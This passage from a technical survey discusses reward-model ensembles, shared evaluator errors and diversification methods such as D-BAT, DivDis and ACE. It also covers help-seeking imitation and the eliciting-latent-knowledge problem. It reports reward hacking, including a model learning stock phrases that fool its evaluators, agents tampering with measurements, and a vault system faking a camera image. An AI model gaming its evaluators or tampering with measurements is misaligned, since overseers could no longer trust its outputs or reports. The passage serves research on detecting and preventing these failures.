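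Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also produced better results. A still larger reward model compared the selected summaries with ordinary ones from the same language model. It preferred the selected summary 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had chosen it, 87.3% when five reward models that differed only in fine-tuning seed had chosen it, and 90.0% when the five differed in pretraining seed. The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the other reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separately trained language model found more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

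In reinforcement learning, an ensemble of five small reward models, each pretrained with a different seed, reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it. When Eisenstein and colleagues made the penalty for drifting from the starting model ten times weaker, a larger model's rating of the summaries fell from −0.37 to −0.82 with the ensemble and from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single small reward model.

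They also found faults that survived in the ensemble:

- Assistants trained to be helpful began to answer in lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but the share rose to about 50% with the ensemble and with three of its five members.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers.

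Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers far from the preference data, and that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way there. The labels probably also contribute to the difference from Coste and colleagues' results, since people's preferences contain patterns that every reward model can learn, such as a slight preference for longer summaries.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) confirms that pretraining has a lasting effect. It compares reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Using reward models from both families together would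 dilute these biases, but not any bias that both have.

### The mean, the lowest score or a penalty for disagreement

For a more cautious estimate than the mean score, an ensemble can use its lowest score or subtract from the mean a penalty proportional to the variance of its scores. The table applies each rule to three invented answers, with a penalty of half the variance.

| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
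|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 7 | 7, 6, 8, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 6 | 6.8 |
| Fools one evaluator | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 16 | 7.2 | 5 | −2.5 |
| Fools all five | 4 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the good one. The two cautious rules correct this, but all three rules rank the worst answer first. An error c that all the evaluators share raises the lowest score by c and leaves the variance unchanged, so neither cautious rule removes it. The variance penalty even slightly favours the answer with the shared error, because it lowers the good answer's score for ordinary disagreement between evaluators.

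The experiments are consistent with this explanation. In Coste and colleagues' best-of-K tests with noisy labels, averaging the reward models' scores led to overoptimization, while the more cautious rules for combining scores did not. Random label noise gives each reward model different errors, which the cautious rules can catch. In Eisenstein and colleagues' test on summaries, averaging did best.

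| How the five scores were combined | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Lowest score | 86.8% | 88.3% |

Changing the pretraining seeds mattered more than changing the rule for combining scores. On Afrin and Shihab's maths problems, selecting by the lowest score and selecting with the penalty each gave a correct answer 10.8% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the mean. That difference is well within the margin of error.

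*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes that a reward model give a probability distribution over scores instead of a single number. This would help against a shared fault only if the distribution were wide where the reward model is wrong.

### Training against several evaluators

Reinforcement learning can amplify a shared error more than best-of-K selection does. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse training with a penalty of weight λ for drifting from the original language model. The best possible result gives each answer a probability proportional to

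original probability × exp(score/λ)

Suppose every answer is equally good, but all ten evaluators overrate one answer by one point. The original model gives that answer once in 100,000 times. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies the overrated answer's odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and its probability rises to 18%. Halving λ raises the probability to 99.98%. If only one of the ten evaluators made the mistake, the average score would be too high by just 0.1, and with λ = 0.1 the odds would rise less than threefold. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that training against an ensemble approaches the result of training on true quality as the ensemble grows, if its errors are unbiased, but that reward hacking persists if the evaluators share errors.

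Evaluators can also share a tendency to reject right answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two language models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The judges were also language models, with thresholds strict enough to discourage guessing. They tended to doubt correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Of the 750 training questions, only twelve asked about such capitals and had answers the model being trained already knew. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of those twelve answers. When tested on new questions after training, the two models refused to name 85% and 95% of such capitals that they had known before training. When Yue and Vance replaced the judges' rejections with equally frequent random ones, the refusal rates were 19% and 50%.

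Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on grade-school maths, using as its reward the average confidence of four evaluators that its answer was correct. One evaluator was the model itself, and the others came from three different developers. Accuracy rose at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to use stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted as signs of a correct solution.

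A small amount of outside information worked better. In a version where the model was its own sole evaluator, Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in the evaluation prompt for 10% of the training problems, and accuracy stayed stable. When they did this for 1% of the problems, accuracy declined only slightly.

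## Training models to disagree on purpose

A diversification method trains two or more models to fit the same labelled data while giving different answers on other, unlabelled inputs. Models trained with different random seeds may also disagree, but nothing in their training encourages it. If one of the hospital's models has learned the drain rule, training a second model to differ from it makes the second more likely to learn about the lung.

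The unlabelled inputs usually come from the new setting. The hospital could use emergency X-rays that no doctor has read yet, which are much cheaper than labelled ones. Lee and colleagues first train the differing models, then use a little outside information, such as a few labels, to choose between them. An engineer can also keep all the models and flag inputs on which they disagree.

### One objective, three kinds of disagreement

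Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, write the training objective of two leading methods in a common form:

total loss = each model's loss on the labelled data, added up + α × average agreement between pairs of models on the unlabelled data

The number α sets the weight given to disagreement. Each method measures agreement differently, and so makes a different assumption about the share of unlabelled inputs on which the intended and spurious rules differ. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) call this share the mix rate in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*.

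D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced, seeks disagreement on every unlabelled input. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that two models give to "collapsed" for the same patient. The agreement penalty is

−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂)

The expression in the outer brackets is the chance that the models would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If the first model gives "collapsed" a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 3.9 when the second model also gives it 0.01, and 0.02 when the second gives it 0.99. The first model is trained normally, and the second is then trained to disagree with it, because training both at once proved unstable.

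Like Nguyen and colleagues' proof, D-BAT assumes that the correct rule is the same in the old and new settings. If so, the first model's error rate in the new setting can't exceed its rate of disagreement there with the model that disagrees with it most while still fitting the training data, and D-BAT searches for that model.

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, aims for statistical independence instead. They point out that a model and its exact opposite disagree on everything but rely on the same feature. DivDis therefore penalises the mutual information between two models' answers on the unlabelled data:

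sum over all pairs of answers (a, b) of P(a, b) · log(P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)))

The first term is zero when the two models' answers are statistically independent. If each model answers "collapsed" half the time, they then disagree on half the inputs. A second term keeps each model's share of "collapsed" answers near a preset value, usually the share in the training labels, so that a model can't bring the first term to zero by giving every input the same answer. The models are separate output layers on one shared network.

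Daniels and colleagues' method, ACE, asks for disagreement only on selected inputs. It needs a lower bound on the mix rate, and each round of training works as follows:

1. For each unlabelled input, calculate how likely the two models are to disagree, using their current probabilities.
2. Select the inputs with the highest values, up to the number that the lower bound implies.
3. Train the models to disagree more confidently on those inputs, and ignore the rest.

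ACE amplifies small existing differences between the models. It gives the correct pair of rules no penalty as long as the true mix rate is at least the lower bound. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair minimises D-BAT's penalty only at a mix rate of 100%, and minimises DivDis's penalty only when the two rules are independent on the unlabelled data, typically at a mix rate of 50%.

### Eight unlabelled patients

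Suppose the hospital's first model has learned the drain rule, and the second model trains on one of three batches of eight unlabelled patients. The last two rows give the mutual information between the first model's answers and a possible second model's answers.

| | Balanced batch | Exceptions only | Emergency patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain in place | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal lung, no drain | 2 | 0 | 6 |
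| Collapsed lung, not yet treated | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Lung re-expanded, drain still in place | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Mix rate | 50% | 100% | 25% |
| Second model copies the drain rule | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Second model uses the lung rule | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

On the balanced batch, DivDis favours the lung rule over a copy of the drain rule. D-BAT trains the second model to disagree with the first on all eight patients, including four for whom the two rules give the same answer. To disagree on those four, the second model would have to contradict the labels of similar patients in the training data.

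When all the patients are exceptions, D-BAT favours the lung rule because it differs from the drain rule on every patient. DivDis penalises the lung rule as heavily as a copy of the drain rule, and favours a second model that differs from the first on four of the eight patients.

Neither DivDis nor D-BAT suits the emergency patients. The first model labels all eight healthy, and a constant answer has no mutual information with anything, so DivDis's main term is zero whether the second model copies the first or uses the lung rule. D-BAT pushes the second model to label all eight collapsed. ACE does better if its lower bound is 25% and it looks only for patients whom the first model labels healthy and the second labels collapsed. If the second model already responds even weakly to the lung's edge, the two untreated patients will probably rank highest, and training will strengthen that response.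 But if the models differ most in how they respond to the image's darkness, ACE will strengthen that difference instead.

Once the models differ, a doctor can find out which one to use by reading just one or two X-rays on which they disagree.

### Results under favourable conditions

Both earlier methods can find rules that ordinary training misses. Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten digit above a picture that the model was supposed to classify. They also used tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data. The table gives the accuracy of the better of two models. In the last column, the unlabelled data came from a different source than the test data. For example, the unlabelled images showed digits above frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks.

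| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit above a coat or dress | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit above a car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tissue slides | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The gain was less than one point on photographs of everyday objects in a new style. D-BAT also made ensembles less confident about unfamiliar inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four models on five kinds of photograph and tested them on other kinds. Ordinary ensembles often gave their answer a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7.

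DivDis needs few labels to choose between its models. On the bird photographs and on similar photographs of celebrities, it did better with four labelled images from the new setting than two other methods did with 128. Lee and colleagues kept the number low by labelling only the images on which the models disagreed most.

The advantage is less clear when the training data contain exceptions to the spurious rule. The researchers compared DivDis with an established method, JTT, on the standard celebrity photographs. When they tuned both using group labels, JTT got 81.1% right in the worst group and DivDis got 55.0%. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

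### Doing without new data

Sometimes the hospital has no images from the new setting at all. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, create diversity using the training examples alone. For each example, they calculate every model's input gradient, which shows how the model's top score would respond to small changes in the input. They then penalise pairs of models whose gradients point the same way:

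penalty = λ × sum over pairs of models and training examples of (gradient of model i · gradient of model j)

All the models must give the right answer on the training examples. If their gradients differ, their answers diverge as inputs move away from those examples.

Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label. Ordinary networks used only the handwritten digit and scored at chance on the other three pictures, in all five repetitions with 32 models. For 16 diversified models, Lee and colleagues quote best accuracies of 72%, 65% and 58% on those three. DivDis did about as well with four models. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, their version of the gradient method found only the digit. It had also failed on their bird photographs. But on the original collages, it beat DivDis when it had up to 96 models.

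Another option is to generate images with feature combinations missing from the training data. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) propose DiffDiv in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*. DiffDiv uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. They trained the model on images whose features were perfectly correlated. When they stopped training at the right time, it produced new combinations, such as hearts in colours they never had in the training data. With too little training the pictures were poor, and with too much the model mostly reproduced the old combinations.

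They then trained ensembles of 100 networks to disagree on the generated images and counted how many relied mainly on something other than the spurious feature. The table shows the best result from five ways of measuring disagreement.

| Images (spurious feature) | Networks that left it, generated images | Networks that left it, real images | Accuracy on familiar data, before and after training on generated images |
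|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes (colour) | 11% | 16% | 100%, about 78% |
| Faces (ethnicity) | 23% | 38% | 92%, 82% |
| Celebrities (pale skin) | 9% | 14% | 86%, 65% |

Without the disagreement term, all 100 networks relied on the spurious feature. Nine dissenting networks out of 100 would be enough to trigger an alarm, but the loss of accuracy on familiar data is serious. An ensemble whose members average 65% accuracy on that data would also flag many inputs that an ordinary network gets right.

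### How much depends on the unlabelled data

Benoit and colleagues tested D-BAT and DivDis at different mix rates. They assumed that someone would always pick the better of the trained models, so their results are the best each method could achieve.

They began with points on a square, where the intended rule splits left from right and the spurious rule splits top from bottom. The first model uses the spurious rule. They proved that at a mix rate of 100%, D-BAT's second model learns the intended rule, while a version of DivDis that also trains its models in sequence learns a diagonal boundary between the two rules. At 50%, the DivDis version learns the intended rule, and D-BAT's second model learns the reverse of the spurious rule, which misclassifies the labelled data.

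The same pattern appeared on images of digits above cars and trucks. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%, and each lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy at other mix rates. Changing α or training more models did not recover the loss. As the mix rate approached zero, accuracy fell to chance because almost none of the available inputs separated the two rules.

The effect was milder on celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and gender again as the spurious feature.

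| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

The wrong non-zero mix cost less than two points here. These are average accuracies, though, and could hide a larger loss in one group.

For a hospital, the mix rate depends on how many emergency patients have an untreated collapsed lung. The hospital can't measure that without labels or a model that already recognises the disease.

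### Why disagreement needs a good learning method

Disagreement alone is a weak guide to the right rule, because models can disagree in so many ways. Eight patients have 2⁸, or 256, possible sets of yes-or-no answers, and a flexible network could produce any of them while still fitting the training data. Benoit and colleagues prove that a large set of models can be diverse without being useful. For eight patients, 15 models can each differ from every other on at least four patients, yet none is right about more than four.

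In practice, inductive bias leads the second model to another fairly simple rule instead of an arbitrary one, so the result depends on the network's architecture and pretraining. Benoit and colleagues compared several combinations of the two on the bird photographs and the everyday objects. The second-best combination scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best, and no combination was best on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of performance, and the network with the highest ImageNet score did badly throughout.

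Adding models did not close the gap. With the second-best network on the bird photographs, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with both two and five models, while DivDis's fell from 49.4% to 48.4%. DivDis's performance also declined with much larger numbers of models, such as 64. Lee and colleagues' collages are a partial exception, since four models found more features in them than two did, but those images were built to contain four separate features.

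The best architecture can also change with the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and built two unlabelled sets to favour different networks. With D-BAT, a simple fully connected network beat a ResNet-18 on the first set, 89.2% to 56.7%, but lost on the second, 55.4% to 77.0%. An engineer therefore can't assume that one network will suit every new batch of unlabelled data.

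### A lower bound instead of an exact mix

ACE needs only a lower bound, which partly addresses these results. Daniels and colleagues compared it with D-BAT and DivDis on six datasets at mix rates from 10% to 100%, and measured how well each pair of models recovered both the intended and spurious rules. DivDis again had its best results at a mix rate of 50%, and D-BAT had its best at 100%. With its bound set at 50%, ACE beat both at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that. With the bound at 10%, it was the best method at a mix rate of 10% but got worse as the mix rate rose.

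So the bound has to be reasonably close to the true rate, and setting it low to be cautious has a drawback. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several bounds and taking the highest one that doesn't sharply increase the loss on held-out data. This gave a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on real photographs. However, they chose the cut-off using information about the true mix rate, which an engineer would not have.

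ACE also handled exceptions in the training data. On the standard bird photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 70.9% with the higher bound and 53.9% with the lower, compared with 67.7% for DivDis and 51.1% for ordinary training. D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 33.1%, and its average accuracy was 60.2%. Pagliardini and colleagues had reported 88.7% for D-BAT on these photographs, so differences in tuning probably explain much of that gap.

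Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to measurement tampering, in which an AI agent interferes with measurements to make a bad outcome look good. They trained small language models on trusted examples, where the measurements were always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" fitted the labels equally well. About 10% of the unlabelled examples were fakes, with good measurements but a bad outcome. The two rules can differ only in this way, since an agent has no reason to tamper when the outcome is good, so the researchers trained only for this kind of disagreement.

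On one dataset, ACE's AUROC for telling real successes from fakes was within 0.01 of the best existing method's 0.985. On the other, it clearly beat DivDis and the simpler baselines but not the best method, which scored 0.961. That method relies on contradictions between measurements. ACE doesn't, so it might still work if an agent tampered with every measurement consistently, but the experiment did not test this.

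### Disagreement without a new rule

Two models can look diverse and still share a rule. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) found this when it trained all the models in an ensemble together to minimise the error of their combined answer. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* separates that error into the strength of the individual models and the diversity between them. For numerical answers and squared error, the relationship is

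error of the average = average error of the models − average squared distance of the models from their average

Suppose the true value is 10. Two models that answer 4 and 16 have an average squared error of 36 and a diversity of 36, so the error of their average is zero. Joint training can therefore succeed by making one model too high and the other too low by the same amount, even if both base their answers on the drain. The paper reports that this false diversity does not carry over to new data, so the ensemble's performance drops more there.

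Diversification methods avoid this problem because each model has to fit the labels by itself. But Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the second model may learn to recognise the new data instead of a new feature. If the emergency department's portable scanner prints a small mark on every image, the second model can follow the drain rule when the mark is absent and reverse it when the mark is present. This satisfies D-BAT completely without using any information from the lung. Daniels and colleagues report a similar limitation for ACE, whose models may disagree based on unrelated features.

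Heat maps can show which parts of an image each model relies on. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, two models gave the same answer, but the heat maps showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. A radiologist could use such maps to reject a model that relies on the scanner's mark.

### Disagreement as a warning about new data

The ease with which a second model can disagree is itself useful information. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, use it to detect changes in the inputs that may make a model less accurate. Their test, the Detectron, works as follows:

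1. Take the model in use and a small batch of new, unlabelled inputs.
2. Train another model of the same kind to fit the old labelled data and to contradict the first model on the new inputs.
3. Train further models to contradict the first one on any new inputs where it has not yet met disagreement.
4. Record the share of new inputs on which at least one of these models disagrees with the original.
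5. Compare this with the share for familiar inputs, and raise a warning if it is significantly higher.

Accuracy on the old data must take priority, or the new models could disagree simply by being bad. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore give each disagreement a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of new inputs. If the new inputs are ten patients, disagreeing on all ten counts for 10/11, slightly less than one correct answer on the old data.

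If the new images differ only in ways that the training method already handles, such as a small shift in position, it should be hard to train a model to disagree about them while still fitting the old data. The Detectron should therefore ignore many harmless changes. In Ginsberg and colleagues' experiments on images and tables of data, it outperformed existing tests, particularly on very small batches, some with only ten inputs. An earlier test that compares a classifier's outputs on old and new data needed about 200 inputs.

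For the hospital, this could work where ten new seeds failed. All ten models classify the untreated patients as healthy, but a model trained to disagree with them can classify those patients as having collapsed lungs and still fit every training label. However, the warning applies to the whole batch and does not show which model is right. If the hospital's original classifier had learned the lung rule, a new model could disagree with it by learning the drain rule, and the Detectron might raise the same warning even though the original classifier worked well. A doctor would still have to read some of the disputed X-rays.

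## When the intended goal and the proxy fit the training data equally well

In perfect confounding, two rules or goals give the same answer on every training input, so nothing in the training data distinguishes them. The hospital's lung rule and drain rule are one example. Another is the game-playing agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end, so that getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define this situation for goals in general, calling a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is optimal for both under every condition available in training.

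### Why more of the same data does not help

Bayes' rule gives the odds between two rules after seeing the data:

P(lung rule | data) / P(drain rule | data) = [P(data | lung rule) / P(data | drain rule)] × [P(lung rule) / P(drain rule)]

The last ratio is the prior odds, the odds before any data. The ratio before it compares how probable the observed labels are under each rule. Under perfect confounding, both rules predict the same label for every X-ray, so that ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. If they start at 1 to 4 against the lung rule, they are still 1 to 4 after a million X-rays.

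A single exception can change this. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong, and the hospital adds one untreated patient labeled "collapsed". The lung rule gives that label a probability of 0.99, and the drain rule gives it 0.01. The odds move from 4 to 1 in favor of the drain rule to 99 to 4 in favor of the lung rule, which makes the lung rule 96% probable.

Gradient descent does not calculate these odds, but inductive bias plays much the same role as the prior. The argument against relying on agreement is then:

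1. The two rules give the same answer on every training input, so the data are equally probable under both.
2. The data therefore leave the odds between the rules where the prior put them.
3. Which rule a training run learns depends on the inductive bias and on chance.
4. Runs that share an architecture and a training procedure share most of their inductive bias, so they tend to learn the same rule.
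5. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the rule is the intended one.

The fourth step holds only if the bias is strong, because with a weak bias different runs could learn different rules. With a strong bias, though, ten runs would agree just as completely if the lung were the easier feature to learn. Their agreement is evidence that the bias is strong, but the hospital still has to find out whether it favours the right rule.

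### Candidates without a way to choose

If the hospital has unlabelled X-rays on which the rules give different predictions, a diversification method may produce one model for each rule. The method can't identify which model the hospital wants. Swapping the two models leaves the total loss unchanged in the objective that Benoit and colleagues use to describe these methods.

Choosing between the models therefore requires a doctor's label on an X-ray where they disagree. If doctors misread one such X-ray in ten, the first label gives odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the model it matches, and a second label that matches the same model raises the odds to 81 to 1.

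Background knowledge can sometimes take the place of a label in deciding which classifier to trust. In Daniels and colleagues' tests on measurement tampering, the two rules could differ only when the outcome was bad, so when the classifiers disagreed, the one to trust was the one that answered "bad". This doesn't work for the hospital, because its two rules can differ in either direction.

### A million ways to label twenty X-rays

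Even to propose good candidates, a learning method has to favour some labellings over others. Twenty unlabelled X-rays, each either "collapsed" or "healthy", can be labelled in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways, all compatible with the training data. Ten labellings chosen at random have about one chance in 100,000 of including the right one. The best of the ten would typically label about 13 of the 20 images correctly.

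Making the models differ does not solve this. Benoit and colleagues proved that even 39 diverse models could all be right about no more than ten of the images.

If every labelling is equally plausible, each label halves the number of labellings left, so the hospital needs 20 labels to classify 20 X-rays and still knows nothing about the next patient. If only 16 rules are plausible and each label eliminates half of those left, four labels are enough, and the remaining rule also gives answers for new patients. Learning from a few labels therefore requires a prior that favours some rules over others.

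### Whether human concepts are natural rules

Daniels and colleagues hope that the favoured rules will be human concepts. They appeal to the natural abstractions hypothesis, the conjecture that different learning systems tend to form many of the same concepts as people. They assume that the boundary of a human concept runs between clusters of similar inputs, where there are few examples. ACE pushes its classifiers' boundaries into these gaps.

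Their results give this some support. On the standard bird photographs, whose training set contains some exceptions, the labels gave only the type of bird. One of ACE's two classifiers still learned to recognise the background, which it identified correctly in 90.7% of test images, while the other identified the type of bird correctly in 92.8%. The corresponding figures for DivDis were 72.9% and 91.0%. However, the researchers chose datasets that each contained two clear human concepts, so the tests do not show what happens when other rules also fit the labels.

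Benoit and colleagues compared two architectures, and their results suggest that what counts as natural depends on the network. Their training images fitted the intended division of ten categories into two groups, but also two other divisions, each suited to one of the networks. Each network did well with D-BAT only when the unlabelled images contradicted the division that suited it. This is weak evidence against natural concepts, though, because an arbitrary grouping of ten categories is less natural than a concept such as "bird".

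Even if the hypothesis is true, it only narrows the set of rules a model might learn. "Has a chest drain" is as natural a concept as "has a collapsed lung", and probably easier to learn.

### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

Diversification cannot separate the two rules if the hospital does not yet have any X-rays on which they differ. The hospital could collect more images, but if the rules differ for only one patient in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 X-rays for a 95% chance of including at least one such patient. It could also wait for such a patient to arrive and ask a doctor then.

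Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove that asking at the right moment can be safe. Their system, the imitator, learns to act as a particular person would, and it can hand any decision back to that person. It works as follows:

1. Give each hypothesis about how the person behaves a prior weight, and update the weights by Bayes' rule after every decision the person makes.
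2. Rank the hypotheses by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number set in advance.
3. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
4. Take each action with that probability, and use whatever probability is left over to ask the person.

Suppose the imitator keeps two hypotheses, one giving "collapsed" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.6. The imitator then answers "collapsed" with probability 0.6, answers "healthy" with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3.

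Suppose the hospital's imitator gives the drain rule a weight of 0.8 and the lung rule 0.2, and α is 0.01, so it keeps both. For an untreated patient, the two rules give opposite answers with certainty. The lowest probability that either rule assigns to each answer is therefore zero, so the imitator always asks the doctor, whose answer eliminates the drain rule. Ten networks with different seeds miss this patient because none of them has learned the lung rule. The imitator catches the case because it keeps every sufficiently plausible hypothesis, including those that ordinary training would not return.

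Cohen and colleagues' guarantees depend on w, the prior weight of the true hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator never drops the true hypothesis. As long as it keeps that hypothesis, an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. The imitator also asks less and less often, because

expected sum of (probability of asking)³ over all decisions ≤ number of actions × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

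In a toy example, an imitator learned how a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients, starting from about half a million hypotheses. Over 32,768 steps, it made 487 queries on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The theorem guarantees much less. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the right-hand side of its bound is about 4.8 quadrillion, so the bound would still hold if the imitator made a query at every step for longer than anyone would use it.

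### How much weight the true hypothesis needs

The guarantee fails if the true hypothesis starts with too little weight. Suppose the lung rule has a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.2, and α is still 0.01. The imitator drops the lung rule, keeps only the drain rule and labels untreated patients healthy without querying the doctor. It never recovers, because it learns only from the doctor's decisions and no longer requests any.

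A smaller α would prevent this but require more questions. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but they have no general way to estimate w. The true hypothesis may also be missing, and they acknowledge that any computational model of a person will differ somewhat from the real person. They think the method may still work if the closest available hypothesis rarely leads to bad events, but they have not proved it. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, note that learners often can't copy an expert everywhere, for example because a robot's sensors and body differ from a person's. Such a learner is bound to make some mistakes, and it has to interact with its environment to find out which ones are serious.

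Some hypotheses might also match the person perfectly until a moment when a wrong prediction would do serious harm. Such a hypothesis fits all the earlier data as well as the true one does. Cohen's forum post about the result, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), started a debate about how much weight these harmful hypotheses would have. A common prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description.

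The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that if the models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising for the intended model to need 100 bits more than a harmful one. The harmful model would then have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as much weight, making the method unworkable. Cohen expected the intended model to be shorter, because a harmful model has to work out the right answer and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program is not always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and run it. Neither could settle the question, which depends on the prior.

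In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on AI alignment theory, sketched a way to limit the number of questions. Let ε be an upper limit on the total weight of harmful hypotheses and δ a lower limit on the weight of the true one. On a yes-or-no decision, the imitator acts if the weight behind one answer exceeds the weight behind the other by more than ε, because the harmful hypotheses can't have tipped the balance. It also acts if no remaining hypothesis supports the other answer. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is then roughly

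log(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε is 1% and δ is 0.1%, that is about 17 questions. Christiano agreed that this works for a person whose behaviour involves no randomness, but thought that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also expected efficient learning methods to run a single hypothesis most of the time, so running many at once could take a lot of compute.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) apply a related idea to agents that learn from reward in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel plan and a lot to lose. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below. If L is 99 and the only possible outcomes are a lasting reward of 1 or −99, the agent hands over control once it gives the bad outcome a 2% chance.

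Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if an unprecedented kind of event is simple enough to describe, a mentor will cause it before the agent's own policy does. The mentor needs to know a safe action but does not have to recognise every dangerous one. The agent also consults its mentors at random, less and less often, and learns to do about as well as the best of them nearly all the time. These proofs still assume that the true environment has positive prior weight.

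### When nobody can check the answer

Asking for help is useful only if the person knows the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines cases in which nobody does. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A prediction model forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and the system chooses a plan whose forecast looks good to people. But the forecast may show a diamond only because the plan involves a convincing fake or tampering with the camera.

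To forecast such a picture, the prediction model presumably has to represent the tampering somehow. The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Getting the reporter to answer according to what the prediction model represents is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

The developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two different reporters fit those cases equally well. One, the direct translator, converts what the prediction model represents into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video. Their answers differ only when something would fool a person. If the labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them.

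Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of getting better labels, and find a possible failure for each.

| Source of better labels | How it could still fail |
|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels what really happened | The reporter simulates the best reasoning people are capable of, which exposes human tricks but not those beyond human understanding |
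| AI assistants first teach people more about the world | The prediction model may learn things that people could learn only at far greater cost |
| A search finds the model of the world that would help people predict best, and people adopt it | That model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" |

They want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any proposal with one plausible failure, however unlikely. They conclude that better labels have to be combined with something that makes training favour the direct translator.

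Several reporters would help if at least one of them were a direct translator. The developers could reject any plan on which the reporters disagreed, even without knowing which reporter was right. They would also reject some safe plans. If every reporter were a human simulator, the developers would get no warning.

### Perfect feedback without a guarantee

Friedl and colleagues turn this problem into a theorem. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent itself considers most likely. They show that the two coincide for sufficiently capable agents with enough information, so it may seem that developers could produce an honest agent by rewarding correct answers. The proof that this is not guaranteed runs as follows:

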